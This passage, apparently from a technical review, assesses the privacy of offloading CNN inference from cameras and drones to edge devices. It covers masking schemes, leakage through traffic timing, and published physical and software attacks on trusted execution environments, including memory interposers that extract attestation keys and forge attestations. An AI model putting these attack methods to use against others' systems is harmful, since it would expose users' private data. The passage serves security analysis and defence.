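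The 2022 scheme can't protect earlier pictures by deleting anything, because the camera keeps using the same pool of 8,192 numbers. A thief who has the pool must still work out which entries make up each mask. With six entries per mask, they could list all 92 billion or so sums of three entries and look for two that add up to almost exactly the masked value. Doing this for a whole picture would take a lot of computation, but someone with a large computer could manage it. With ten entries per mask, they would have to list about 3 × 10¹⁷ sums of five entries, which makes this method impractical for most attackers.

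Homomorphic encryption has a similar weakness. The client has to keep a decryption key, which it usually reuses for many pictures, so anyone who steals the key can decrypt all the traffic they have recorded. One-time masks are safer in this respect, provided the camera erases them.

The owner's computer needs the same care, because it creates the masks. In Tian and colleagues' tests, one laptop served as both the owner's computer and the edge device. This is fine for measuring speed, but in real use it would let the edge device unmask every picture.

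### Who objects to giving away the model

The most obvious objection comes from companies that sell models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes a model that costs millions of dollars to develop and warns that customers could copy or reverse-engineer it once it runs on hardware the provider doesn't control. LEP-CNN increases this risk by letting edge devices fetch the model whenever an IoT device comes within range, so a drone that uses ten edge devices in one flight may leave a copy on each of them.

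Someone with a copy of the weights can also use gradient descent to find a small change to a picture that makes the network choose the wrong label, and can test it as often as they like without going near the camera. A printed version is less certain to work at another angle or in different light. If the owner trained the model on private photographs, the weights may also reveal something about those photographs.

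Knowing the weights helps an operator who exploits the alarm, because choosing useful errors for the earlier layers requires knowing how those errors will affect the later layers. It doesn't help anyone unmask the pictures, since the one-time-pad proof already assumes that the edge device has the weights.

Tian and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that most work on private offloading also makes it. A better defence is that many owners use a public model and have nothing to hide. The assumption is harder to justify for a company that has paid to train its own model.

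Hiding the weights from a single helper is difficult. In Soter, as Saini and colleagues explain, the TEE multiplies a layer's weights by one secret number before giving them to the graphics processor, then divides the result by the same number. This takes very little computation, but whoever controls the graphics processor still learns how large each weight is relative to the others. The graphics processor also receives the layer's real input, so the method would not hide pictures.

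A compromise is to offload only the public part of a model. Developers often take the convolutional layers of a public network and train new final layers for their own task. The owner could give the edge device the public layers and run the private ones on the camera. Tian and colleagues' timings show what this would cost with AlexNet on the first-generation Raspberry Pi:

| Layers that stay on the Pi | Total time per image | Speedup over running everything on the Pi |
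|---|---|---|
| None of the linear layers | 3.5 s | 35.6 times |
| The last fully-connected layer | 3.8 s | 33 times |
| All three fully-connected layers | 7.0 s | 18 times |

Keeping just the last layer therefore takes little extra time and prevents the edge device from changing the final scores directly. Saini and colleagues criticise a similar approach for language models, in which only the most sensitive layers run inside a TEE, because it leaves the other layers exposed, though that matters less if those layers are already public.

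### What the timing reveals

Tian and colleagues' security camera contacts the edge device only after the camera's sensor has gone off, so the device can infer from any request that something triggered the sensor. Their drone's requests also reveal information, because the drone first runs a quick analysis on board and offloads only the frames in which it may have found something.

In the camera example, an alarm leads to five CNN requests, which in LEP-CNN's number format produce a burst of about 100 MB lasting around 18 seconds. Encrypting the WiFi connection hides the contents but not the amount of data, so a neighbour with a radio receiver could record when the bursts occur. After a few weeks, they might know when the residents usually leave and come home. If the requests came from a drone, the operators of the edge devices along its route could tell roughly where it had found something.

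Message sizes also reveal information. For AlexNet's first layer, the device sends 3.1 MB and receives 5.8 MB, and for the second it sends 1.4 MB and receives 3.7 MB. An outsider can recognise the network from this pattern. That is harmless if the camera always uses the same network, but if it runs a face recognition network whenever AlexNet finds a person, anyone watching the traffic would know which pictures had people in them.

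The formal definitions allow these leaks. The simulator receives the layer sizes and the number of images as input, and the definitions don't cover when messages arrive. A scheme can therefore meet the definitions and still reveal when someone is at home.

The camera can hide its real requests among fake ones. Uniformly masked data looks exactly like random numbers, so the camera can generate random numbers on the spot, send them as a fake request, and ignore the answers. This uses none of the stored masks. The camera only has to send the usual eight messages at the usual intervals.

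The difficulty is choosing how often to send them. The camera analyses 720 pictures a day on average, or one every two minutes. If it sends exactly one request every two minutes, real or fake, its total traffic stays the same, but an alarm with five pictures takes about ten minutes to process. To respond almost as quickly as before, it would have to send a request every four seconds, which comes to about 440 GB a day. Four-byte numbers would reduce this to about 90 GB. A camera with mains power and a fast local network could manage that, but a drone would soon drain its battery.

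### Trusted hardware in a stranger's machine

A TEE on the edge device could replace the masks. The camera would ask for an attestation, a digital signature showing which program is running inside the TEE, and check it with the chip manufacturer's public key. It would then encrypt the picture, send it once and wait for the result, with no round trips in between because the TEE could run the activation layers too. If the hardware worked as promised, the operator would see neither the picture nor the weights and couldn't falsify the answer.

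TEEs are also much faster than cryptography. Tramèr and Boneh ran a small eight-layer CNN inside an Intel SGX TEE at 450 images a second. Gazelle, a cryptographic system, needed 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic per image on a network of that size.

The edge device's operator can open the case. KU Leuven announced in 2025 that its researchers had extracted data from protected cloud servers using a home-made module that cost less than 50 euros. The attack, Battering RAM, requires limited access to the motherboard. The module is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory stick and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the interposer makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker access protected data.

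Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did something similar with DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The attack works because server TEEs encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time. When the processor signs something, it looks up table entries selected by its secret key. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry, then works out the key by watching which entries the processor reads.

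Chuang and colleagues used this method to obtain an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine. With such a key, an operator can sign a false attestation for any computer. A camera that checked the attestation would accept it and send its picture to an ordinary machine instead of a genuine TEE.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of a DDR5 attack to $159 in parts. Its interposer takes minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory down. The interposer introduces an error into a write command, so that the memory discards the command, and then suppresses the warning. The processor later reads the old data and can't detect that it is out of date, because the data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, an attacker can use this to make a modified program pass attestation as the original.

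Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets the software managing the virtual machines read and change their protected memory. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected AMD virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract, using only software, the secret that an older generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its attestation keys. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of its current processors this way.

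The manufacturers reply that they never promised protection against interposers. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. Server TEEs rely on the operator to keep the building secure, which is reasonable for a large data centre with guards and locked racks. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a TEE is in such a data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in one.

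These precautions don't suit edge computing. The helper might be a games console in a neighbour's flat or a box beside a road, and the camera's data has to be protected from the person who controls the building. Checking the location is also hard. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

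The published attacks mostly concern servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their attack needn't worry owners of ordinary laptops and phones. According to *TEE Anchor*, the desktop version of SGX that Tramèr and Boneh used resisted this type of attack because it encrypted the same data differently each time. But its protected memory was small, and Intel has since dropped SGX from its new desktop and laptop processors.

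LEP-CNN's masks hide pictures from someone with physical access to the edge device better than Slalom does. An interposer in LEP-CNN's edge device would capture only masked numbers, which the operator already has. Slalom's TEE, by contrast, is in the operator's machine and handles both the masks and the unmasked picture.

LEP-CNN needs the camera to be secure, but a Raspberry Pi doesn't encrypt its memory. AMD has announced tamper-resistant chips for AI at the edge of the network, with production due to begin in the first half of 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. A protective layer covers the back of the chip and prevents it from starting if someone has tampered with the layer. The layer isn't designed to stop interposers, which sit on the memory connection outside the chip. The chips can perform up to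 369 trillion operations a second, so a camera that had one wouldn't need to offload AlexNet.
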